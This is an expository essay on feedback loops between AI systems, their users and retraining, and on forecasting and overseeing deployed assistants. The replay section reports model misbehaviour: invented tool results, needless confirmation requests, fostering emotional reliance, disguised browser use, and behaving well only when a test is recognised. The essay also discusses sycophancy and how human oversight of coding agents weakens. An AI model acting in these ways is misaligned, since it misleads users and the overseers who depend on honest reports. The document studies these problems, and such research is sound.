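If the bank predicts a 20% default rate, 15% of borrowers default. It retrains its model on this result and predicts 15%, and 12.5% default. The predictions continue down towards 10%, where prediction and outcome match. This is a stable point, meaning that retraining the model on the behaviour it has caused leaves it unchanged.

At 10%, the bank's model is perfectly calibrated for this group, so an auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong, even though the model's predictions cause half of the defaults.

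Stability doesn't guarantee the lowest prediction error either. In a version of another example from the paper, a coin lands heads with probability

0.7 + 0.2 × (prediction − 0.5)

A prediction of 75% is stable because it makes the true probability of heads 75%. But a prediction of about 83% has a smaller average squared error, 0.183 compared with 0.188. Although it overstates the probability of heads, it also raises that probability, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A system designed to minimise error could therefore reduce its error by making people more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the stable and lowest-error models are close together when predictions have little influence on outcomes.

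Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends on what each round does to a small deviation from that point. In the bank example, each round halves the deviation. Other loops could enlarge it or reverse its direction.

| Multiplier | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.73 | 2.07 | 2.49 |
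| −1.2 | 1 | −1.2 | 1.44 | −1.73 | 2.07 | −2.49 |

With a multiplier of 1.2, the loop is reinforcing, so the deviation keeps growing, while with −1.2 each correction overshoots. Traffic forecasts can overshoot in this way, since drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it, and the next forecast then sends them elsewhere.

The toy example can also overshoot. When users check more as errors rise, the multiplier near the stable point of 35% is about 0.55, so the share of bad answers approaches that point smoothly. If users reacted ten times as strongly, the stable point would fall to 12.5%, but the multiplier there would be about −1.2. The share of bad answers would then go from 10% to 15.5%, 9.2%, 16.4% and 8.2% as users alternately checked more and less. If OpenAI did overcorrect for GPT-5's coldness with GPT-5.1, that would be an example of overshoot.

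Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a single stable point if

sensitivity × abruptness / curvature < 1

Sensitivity is the most that the data can shift for a given change in the model. The other two terms describe the training loss, which is the penalty for wrong predictions. Abruptness is the most that the slope of the loss can change for a small change in the data or the model, and curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting. The left-hand side is an upper limit on the size of the multiplier.

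If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts 0.5 or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. No stable point exists, so the model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

The proof needs a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum. The losses of large neural networks don't have this shape, so the proof guarantees nothing about a chatbot. The multiplier is still the right thing to ask about, because compounding can only continue if a change in the model leads, through its users, to a larger change in the same direction. The multiplier depends on several links. If a change in the model has little effect on how people check its output, or their checking has little effect on the reward, the whole loop is weak even if the other links are strong.

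### When the model's influence is strong

For years the main convergence results required a model to have only a small influence on its own data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can also settle when the influence is large, provided that something outside the loop affects the outcome too. His example is a video platform that promotes the videos it expects people to watch for longest. Suppose that

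watch time = q + b × predicted watch time

where q is the part due to the video's quality and b is the effect of promotion. The developer also adds a penalty, d, for large predictions, which changes the multiplier to

b / (1 + d)

With no penalty, the predicted watch time of a video with a q of 2 minutes and a b of 1.2 grows without limit. With a d of 1, the multiplier falls to 0.6 and the prediction settles at 2 / (1 + 1 − 1.2), or 2.5 minutes. A video half as good, with a q of 1 minute, settles at 1.25 minutes, so the platform ranks the two correctly. But the penalty makes every prediction half the actual watch time, which is 5 minutes for the first video and 2.5 minutes for the second.

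Even the ranking can be wrong if promotion helps some videos more than others. A third video with a q of 3 minutes and a b of only 0.5 settles at 3 / (1 + 1 − 0.5), or 2 minutes, below the video with a q of 2. Hardt's formulas allow for this case, and it may be the more realistic one. Flattering or sensational material could plausibly gain more from exposure than careful material of higher quality, and the loop would then favour it even after settling.

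Hardt applies the same idea to models trained on a mixture of human and machine-written text. If the machine-written share is λ, each round multiplies the model's deviation from the human text by λ. When 90% of the text is machine-written, 22 rounds are enough to reduce the deviation to a tenth of its original size. Keeping all the old training data makes the deviation shrink much more slowly. If half of each new batch is human text, the deviation after 1,000 rounds is about a tenth of what it was after 10 rounds.

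These results assume unlimited data, perfect training and, more importantly, human text that the model hasn't influenced. If people have started to write and judge the way the model does, new text collected from them is no longer independent of the model.

### Recommenders, police patrols and attention spans

Recommender systems, which choose videos, products or routes for people, have had retraining loops for much longer than chatbots have. In *Human-AI Coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) define coevolution as the process in which people and algorithms continually influence each other. They found only a handful of studies that model the whole loop.

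Ensign and colleagues simulated software that sends police to the district with the highest predicted crime. If two districts have equal crime but one has 11 recorded offences and the other 10, every officer goes to the first. They find more crime there, so the software sends them back the next day. The records increasingly overstate the first district's share of crime, even though nobody has entered a false one. Ensign and colleagues corrected the simulated loop by making the software less likely to send police to a district as it took in the crimes they discovered there.

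In a theoretical study by Jiang and colleagues, a recommender that predicted users' preferences perfectly narrowed their interests faster than one that made errors, so better prediction is not always a remedy. Adding some randomness to users' choices and enlarging the pool of items slowed the narrowing.

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, argue for models that follow individual users, whereas performative prediction describes whole populations. In one simple example,

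next attention span = 0.5 × current attention span + video quality

watch time = video quality × attention span

If quality stays at 1, the user's attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If the platform raises quality to 2, watch time jumps to 4, then rises to 6, 7 and eventually 8 as the user's attention span grows. An A/B test that stopped at the first measurement would record only a third of the eventual gain, and it would underestimate a slow harm in the same way.

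Most of this evidence comes from simulations and equations, because outsiders can't see the real loops. Pedreschi and colleagues say researchers would need to know, for each round, what the system recommended, how people reacted and how the company retrained the system on those reactions. Published data usually cover only people's choices, and platforms don't reveal how often they retrain.

Research on people working with AI has a similar gap. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and found mutual adaptation in only 7. Only the AI adapted in 8, only the people adapted in 12, and neither did in the other 23. Only 11 of the 50 followed the interaction beyond a single episode, and a study that stops after one episode can't detect changes that build up over many. Moghaddam and Alipour chose works to cover as many mechanisms as possible, so 7 in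 50 is not an estimate for the whole field. At least one of the 7 is mainly theoretical. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, identify how to connect short experiments with long-term dynamics as one of the main unsolved questions.

### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to find a loop of this kind in chatbot use. It suggests that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs, until a population becomes fixed on ideas that may be false.

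In their mathematical model, many users and one AI try to estimate the same quantity. Each user makes a new, imperfect measurement every round and also consults the AI, which has combined all the users' beliefs. Users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence. The group locks in to a false belief when

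number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

where a trust of 1 means treating the other's belief as just as reliable as one's own. Every user gains the same amount of real evidence each round, but above this threshold the double-counted confidence grows by a constant factor. Early errors eventually swamp everything measured later. In 15 simulated runs with the product at 0.9, beliefs converged on the truth. With the product at 1.1, every run ended at a false value.

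The model explains how double counting could cause lock-in, but it doesn't show that real trust is above the threshold. With 100 users, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to cross it, so lock-in looks almost inevitable for a product with millions of users. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The users in the model also never talk to one another, and never realise that the AI has been learning from them.

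The researchers also simulated the process in words. They had GPT-4.1 Nano play both 100 people with opinions on a contested topic, such as whether population decline is good for the young, and an authority that summarised their views. After repeated consultations, the simulated people converged near one end of the scale on all four topics tested. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and language models may be more easily influenced than people are.

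Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, diversity should decline faster after the release of a new version trained on more recent human data.

On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes they could examine. The rest of the evidence is mixed. Over the whole period, diversity on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between them. All six variants pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not.

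A change in trend at an update is far from proof of lock-in. A new version may be better at different things and so attract different questions. People may also discuss a narrower range of concepts without believing anything false. Most importantly, the data cannot show that the new version had learned from views the old one had shaped, which a feedback loop would require. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. They suggest randomised experiments, which chatbot companies are best placed to run.

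### The argument for compounding, premise by premise

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) states the worrying conclusion outright. Biased outputs shape people's decisions, the decisions flow into the data for the next model, and so the biases grow with each generation. The argument needs four premises:

1. People who use a model adopt some of its errors, or get worse at noticing them.
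2. Their altered judgement reaches the training data.
3. Training on that data makes the errors more common.
4. The new model then alters people's judgement by more than the old one did, and nothing outside the loop stops this from continuing.

Laboratory experiments provide good evidence that people adopt a model's errors. In the faces experiment by Glickman and Sharot, participants chose "sad" 50.7% of the time in their first block of trials with the biased network and 61.4% in the last. They answered before seeing the network's answer for each face, so they weren't simply copying it. They changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with the network, compared with 11% of disagreements with another person. In a related task with moving dots, participants thought a biased algorithm had influenced them less than an accurate one, though both had influenced them equally. People who don't know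 that a system has changed their judgement have little reason to correct for it.

How much altered human judgement reaches the training data depends on the source of the feedback. Users' clicks and the edits they keep reflect it directly. Labels from annotators who never use the model would reflect it much less, and results from a program that runs tests hardly reflect it at all.

Training a model doesn't amplify every bias in its data. Glickman and Sharot trained their network on several sets of labels, each with roughly the same small bias towards "sad".

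| Labels used for training | Lean in the labels | Lean in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, with a few switched to "sad" | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers, 63% correct | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers, with a few switched to "sad" | 3 points | 50 points |

The less accurate the labels were, the more the network amplified their bias, and in the extreme case it called every set of faces sad. If the same holds for feedback on language models, training will amplify shared biases most on the tasks people judge worst. This is a stronger reason to connect jagged assessment with compounding error than the general claim that AI amplifies bias.

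The idea that the effect grows with each trip round the loop has the least support. In the faces experiment, people's lean grew from about 3 points to about 6, a multiplier of roughly 2, but the experiment covered only one trip and used a brief, unfamiliar task. People in the original group also reduced their lean unaided with practice, from 56.7% "sad" answers in the first block to 51.9% afterwards. Nobody has published a multiplier for a deployed assistant. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has been falling from one generation of its models to the next, which counts against the claim that every new model must be more distorted than the last.

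### What could break the loop

Rewards that a program can check bypass most human judgement, so a developer who relies on them more should have a weaker feedback loop. Hardt's results support this, since even a small outside signal can prevail over strong feedback. But the signal has to reach the task. If each kind of task develops separately, his formula gives a prediction of zero for any task without an outside signal. A developer can't use a proof checker to find out whether a model has been fair about somebody's quarrel with a friend. Training on checkable work might improve a model's honesty in general, but that would need testing. It could also make matters worse for other tasks, because users who see excellent results on work they can check may stop checking the rest, as in the toy example.

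Some errors, such as careless users' random clicks, cancel out. Opposite biases needn't, because a model can learn to give each user the error that user prefers. Omissions are also unlikely to cancel out, because most people overlook the same omissions. Variety among people may still slow a feedback loop. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* cites an experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity as they revised stories, while groups that included people balanced creativity and diversity better.

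Users also learn, which is probably the strongest objection when they can see the errors. Players of the game with Marvin worked out which objects it got wrong, and Cursor's claim that users report hacks is most convincing for hacks that get in their way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes a proof that retraining can still converge when inaccurate predictions make people trust a system less. But this correction comes late. In the hiring experiments described in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, people followed a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly, and pushed back only when the bias was strong. Such users could keep a bias below the level they notice but let it persist there indefinitely, much as the toy users did at 35%.

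Users can also lose trust in an assistant without learning to judge its answers. A bookkeeper who discovers one missing refund may stop asking the assistant for formulas. That makes her safer, but the developer no longer gets feedback from the one user who knew what was wrong.

Competition could correct a model's errors if customers could tell which model was more reliable and moved to it. Where they can't tell, they will choose the model they like better, and competition will strengthen the same pressure that user feedback exerts within a company. Rivals can still help because their models sometimes disagree. If two assistants give the bookkeeper monthly totals that differ by the value of her refunds, she has a reason to look for the cause. She gets no such warning if both companies have trained on feedback from people who miss refunds and both totals leave them out.

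## What can be forecast about a deployed system

Nobody can calculate where a real assistant's feedback loop will lead without a measured multiplier for that loop. Deployed systems may still be predictable in other senses. "Unpredictable" can mean at least four things, and a forecaster needs a different response to each.

### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

Some quantities are unknown only because nobody has measured them. A bookkeeper who doesn't know how often her AI assistant leaves refunds out of its formulas could get a fair idea by checking 200 of them.

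Some outcomes depend on the order of events. Suppose an assistant writes nine kinds of formula well and one badly, and users give up on it at the first bad formula. A user may leave after the first formula or see nine good ones before the bad one, depending on the order of their tasks. Users therefore form different habits and give the developer different feedback, even though the model and the tasks are the same. If the order is random, the developer can still forecast that users will try 5.5 formulas on average. Forecasting is harder when one early event affects everybody, as one extra recorded offence did in the simulated police patrols.

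Some systems are so sensitive that tiny differences in their starting state eventually change everything, which mathematicians call chaos. A simple example is the rule

next x = 4 × x × (1 − x)

for numbers between 0 and 1. If two starting values differ by a millionth, the gap roughly doubles each round on average, and after about 20 rounds the two sequences have nothing in common. Knowing the rule exactly doesn't help, because nobody can measure the starting value precisely enough.

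A forecast can also change what it forecasts. The bank's predictions of default partly fulfilled themselves, but a forecast can also defeat itself. Suppose a developer announces how many of an assistant's formulas will put errors in users' accounts, and users check more carefully when the figure is higher:

actual error rate = 9% − 0.5 × announced error rate

If the developer announces 9%, the actual rate is 4.5%, and the forecast is wrong because people believed it. If the developer announces 6%, the actual rate is also 6%. A forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can therefore allow for their reaction when making it.

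Many quantities in the loop between people and AI systems are unmeasured. Outcomes can also depend on the order of events, since poor early results on one kind of task can put users off another, and forecasts can change outcomes wherever users or developers act on them. The claim that the loop is chaotic, however, is only an assertion, and an unstable loop need not be chaotic. In the toy example where users react ten times as strongly to errors, the swings grow for a while and then settle into a regular alternation between about 6% and 19% bad answers, which is easy to forecast. Similar equations can become chaotic when reactions are stronger still, but nobody has shown that users of a real assistant react that strongly.

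Uneven capability doesn't imply chaos either. A model that always gets plain totals right and always leaves out refunds is uneven, but anyone who has mapped its errors can predict them. A model may also change its answer when a user changes one word of the request. This single-step sensitivity amounts to chaos only if the difference keeps growing as each output affects the next round.

### Why testing the model is not enough

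A more careful argument for pessimism is that testing a model cannot, by itself, forecast how it will behave in use. People decide what to ask the model, so the mix of tasks depends on the model itself. Vafa and colleagues therefore distinguish human-deployed performance from a test score. Users also change as they use the model, and their reactions to it affect later versions.

Suppose tests show that an assistant fails on 1% of plain formulas and 30% of those with adjustments such as refunds. If adjustments make up 5% of requests, the overall failure rate is

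0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%

If good results encourage people to hand over harder work and the share of such work rises to 20%, the failure rate rises to 6.8%, even though the model hasn't changed and the tests were accurate.

How much the mix of tasks changes depends on how different the new model is. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had a later model write the next reply. They compared GPT-5.4's replies in conversations that people had started with GPT-5.2 with its replies in conversations from its own release. For the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, the choice of conversations changed the measured rate by a factor of about 2.5 at most. That is a modest error for behaviours that are often very rare, but the two models were closely related. The researchers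 warn that a model with new abilities could attract quite different requests.

There is also some evidence that the rate of misbehaviour changes while a model is in service. In the same data, the typical rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Users may have changed what they asked, but OpenAI also updated its system prompts during these periods, so the variation can't all be attributed to users adapting.

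Later updates matter only for forecasts that extend past the next update. At Cursor, that update could be five hours away. A company that runs a fixed model on its own servers can ignore later updates until somebody replaces the model.

The premises hold to different degrees. The argument shows that testing the model is not enough to forecast how a deployed system will behave, but it doesn't rule out forecasting, because a developer can collect the missing information about tasks and users.

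### When people will not work without AI

Collecting that information gets harder once people depend on the system. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in its experiments. It had conducted the early-2025 trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI but believed it had sped them up. The programmers listed tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task.

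In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The table shows the results of both trials.

| Participants | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

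The later figures suggest a speed-up, but METR considers them unreliable and thinks they probably understate it. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that might take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

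An invented example shows how much this kind of selection can matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the researchers measure a saving of only about 8%.

Other problems also made it hard to measure the time saved. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others did unrelated work while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. Some had started choosing different kinds of task because they had agents, so even a perfect measurement of time saved per task would have missed part of the effect.

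METR has since tried giving everyone the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. But because the pilot compared two AI models on one task, it can't replace the earlier estimate of how much AI helps compared with no AI, or show which tasks people would have chosen.

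### Trends across many tasks

Broad trends in capability are easier to forecast because they don't depend on what users do. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model has an even chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025.

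The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the trend continues, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 86 hours in six months. A 10% error in the doubling time would change that forecast to 77 or 97 hours, while a 2.3-fold error in the level would change it to 37 or 197 hours.

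A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

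On 14 January 2026, Cotra extrapolated to a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By early March she judged this much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That estimate had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, since METR's old tasks had become too easy to separate the best models. November's figure of 27 hours looks close to her January median, but it comes from a harder set of tasks, so it doesn't settle whether she was right to think her forecast too low.

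A time horizon also doesn't show which tasks a model will complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated testing could reveal which tasks belonged in each group.

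The trend also does not carry over directly to other work. OpenAI measured its own agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that these agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures at an 80% success rate, and 41 times as long as Google's.

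The gap is a good reason not to use METR's time horizons as a forecast for a particular workplace. It doesn't make METR's chart wrong, though Naam's title suggests it does. METR uses self-contained tasks with clear success criteria and times people who are new to them. It warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work.

Work that depends on judgement is even harder to forecast. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models have improved at this, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Opus 5.5. But Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

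### Replaying real conversations

A developer can forecast a particular behaviour by testing a model on real requests. Williams and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had each candidate model write new replies in users' past conversations with an earlier model, and used another model to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they counted again in real traffic. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

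They compared this with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour and cover nine of the 20 categories. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a category would become more or less common.

| Size of the actual change | Number of cases | Replay correct | Difficult prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
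| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

Replay's score of 12 out of 13 on large changes is impressive, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 cases, the score is 20 against 16. Nine of the 13 large changes also came from earlier releases that the team analysed afterwards. The other four were forecasts for GPT-5.4, and replay got all four right.

Predicting the actual rate was harder. In 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than a guess that nothing would change, but on the researchers' main overall measure it did no better than that guess. The table gives two successes and two failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

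| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The last forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between their replay system and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix. The error on emotional reliance is more worrying here, because reliance can build up as a person and a model respond to each other, and replay tests only one reply. This explanation is possible but not established, and simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

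The scored forecasts weren't strictly made before release. The team registered predictions before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026, then improved the method and revised the predictions in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

Replayed conversations are also harder to recognise as tests than made-up ones are. When the researchers asked a model whether transcripts came from tests, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is therefore less likely to mislead a developer who uses replay.

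Outsiders can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023–2024. When they compared two models, predictions from WildChat correctly identified the one that would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases. Estimates of the rate of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Neither source is much use for predicting very rare failures, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million.

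### Rewards, staged releases and comparison groups

Replay needs a finished model, but a developer can look for some problems before training starts. The method follows from the covariance result of Shapira and colleagues. The developer collects many answers from the starting model, marks which ones show a behaviour such as flattery, and checks whether those answers tend to earn more reward at the planned optimisation pressure. OpenAI did something similar, after the behaviour had already appeared, when it traced the goblins to the Nerdy reward.

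This check predicts the direction of the first round of training much better than the result of a long run. It can also miss behaviours that are rare at the start. If one answer in 10,000 shows a behaviour, a sample of 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of containing no examples of it, but training could still make the behaviour common if the reward for it is high enough.

A developer can release a new model in stages, starting with a small random group of users. Suppose a harmful kind of reply occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies under the old model and 20 times under the new one. With 100,000 replies from each, the difference of 10 is less than twice the typical variation due to chance, which is about 5.5. With a million replies from each, the difference is 100 and the typical variation is about 17, so the developer can be confident that the increase is real. But a staged release can reveal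 only problems that the developer measures, and OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o didn't measure sycophancy.

Measuring slow changes in users requires a comparison group that keeps the old model for months. The developer could then briefly swap models for half of each group to separate the effects of changes in users from the effects of changes in the model. This table gives invented results for the share of formulas that put an error in a user's accounts.

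| Users' previous six months | Old model on the day | New model on the day |
|---|---|---|
| With the old model | 6% | 4% |
| With the new model | 9% | 6% |

The new model is better for both groups. But people who have used it for six months check less, so they let through 6% of errors, the same share as the comparison group with the old model. A test on the first day would have predicted a drop from 6% to 4%, but that improvement would be gone after six months.

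Such groups are hard to maintain. Users who know that others have a better model may leave or use a competitor's, much as METR's developers avoided tasks they would have to do without AI. The AI developer also has to keep feedback from the main group out of the comparison group's model. Comparing two recent versions may be more realistic than asking anyone to go without AI, though it can't measure habits that both groups have acquired.

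### A specimen forecast

A useful forecast has to say what it measures, for whom and when, and how it expects users to respond. Take the assistant that fails on 1% of plain formulas and 30% of those with adjustments. Its developer could write:

> We give an 80% chance that between 5% and 9% of the spreadsheet formulas the assistant writes for small businesses in the third month after release will be wrong. We assume that we will not retrain the model before then, and that good results will lead users to hand over harder work, raising adjustments from 5% of formula requests to between 15% and 25%.

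If adjustments made up 15% of requests, the failure rate would be 5.35%, and at 25% it would be 8.25%. The developer could have accountants check a random sample of 2,000 formulas in the third month and record how many involved adjustments. If 12% of the formulas were wrong and adjustments had risen to nearly 40% of requests, the developer would have misjudged how often users would ask for them. If adjustments were still at 20%, the same error rate would mean that the tests had underestimated how often the model fails.

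## Oversight when the overseers' judgement is part of the loop

Oversight here means noticing and correcting bad behaviour in a system that people already use. The overseers are often the users and annotators whose approval helped to train the system. If they overlook missing refunds in an assistant's formulas, their approval trains the assistant to leave refunds out, and the lack of complaints then makes the formulas look sound. Accountants who check a random sample of formulas can find errors that users missed, but most oversight is less independent than that.

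### Why the worst-watched area can look safest

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the errors in an assistant's plain formulas but only 30% of the errors in formulas with adjustments such as refunds. If each group contains 100 errors, they report 90 in the plain formulas and 30 in the adjusted ones, so the group they check badly looks three times as safe.

A developer who relies on these reports will focus on plain formulas. Suppose retraining cuts the errors in those formulas to 20, while approval of the unnoticed errors doubles the number in the other area.

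| Type of formula | Errors before | Reported before | Errors after | Reported after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 90 | 20 | 18 |
| With adjustments | 100 | 30 | 200 | 60 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 220 | 78 |

Reports fall by 35% while errors rise by 10%. Reports would also fall if the reviewers simply grew tired and caught fewer errors.

Deman (2026), in a working paper on algorithmic bias and EU law, describes a real case of selective detection. Street Bump, a smartphone app that collected data on road conditions in Boston, under-reported potholes in poorer neighbourhoods, where fewer people owned smartphones. Closer watching leads to over-reporting instead. In an analysis by Lum and Isaac that Deman cites, the crime-prediction software PredPol directed drug policing in Oakland at Black residents about twice as often as at White residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar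 rates. As in the simulated police patrols, the resulting records seem to confirm the prediction.

A developer who knew that reviewers caught 90% of the errors in one area and 30% in another could correct their counts of 90 and 30 by dividing by those rates, which gives 100 errors in each area. But reviewers can't count the errors they never noticed, and they may not know where their judgement is weak.

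Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, used a video game about landing a spaceship to test how well people predict the failures of a person and of a neural network. After playing 30 rounds themselves, 119 students watched partial recordings of landings flown by one or the other and predicted whether each would succeed. The researchers had adjusted the game so that both pilots succeeded equally often, but the network tended to come down outside the target and slide across to it. Students who knew which pilot was flying correctly predicted 66% of the person's failures and 54% of the network's, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed they had done equally well on both. The gap was similar among students who didn't know which pilot was flying, so the network's unfamiliar flying style probably caused it.

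The students had no feedback on their predictions, and people who supervise a real system have more time to learn how it behaves. But anyone who has to step in before a system fails needs to make this kind of prediction.

### How people supervise agents as they gain experience

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands. Until August 2026, its default was to ask the user to approve each action. Users could turn on automatic approval and could interrupt the agent while it worked.

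Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with about 5% for new users.

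Anthropic favours the interpretation that as people get used to the agent, they stop checking every step and instead watch for moments when they need to intervene. Another interpretation is that they become less careful. The rise in interruptions is some evidence for the first, because people who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt more.

But part of the rise may only reflect a change in how people oversee the agent. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing one, while someone who uses automatic approval has to interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the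 user already had enough help to continue alone. None of these figures measure how many errors people missed.

People also seem to supervise harder work less closely. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step is less practical on a long job. The longest stretches of unattended work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, though the median turn still lasted about 45 seconds.

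How much people lose by giving up step-by-step approval depends on how well it worked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test this, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while an automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

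Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. The result is strong evidence that people stop reading frequent, routine requests.

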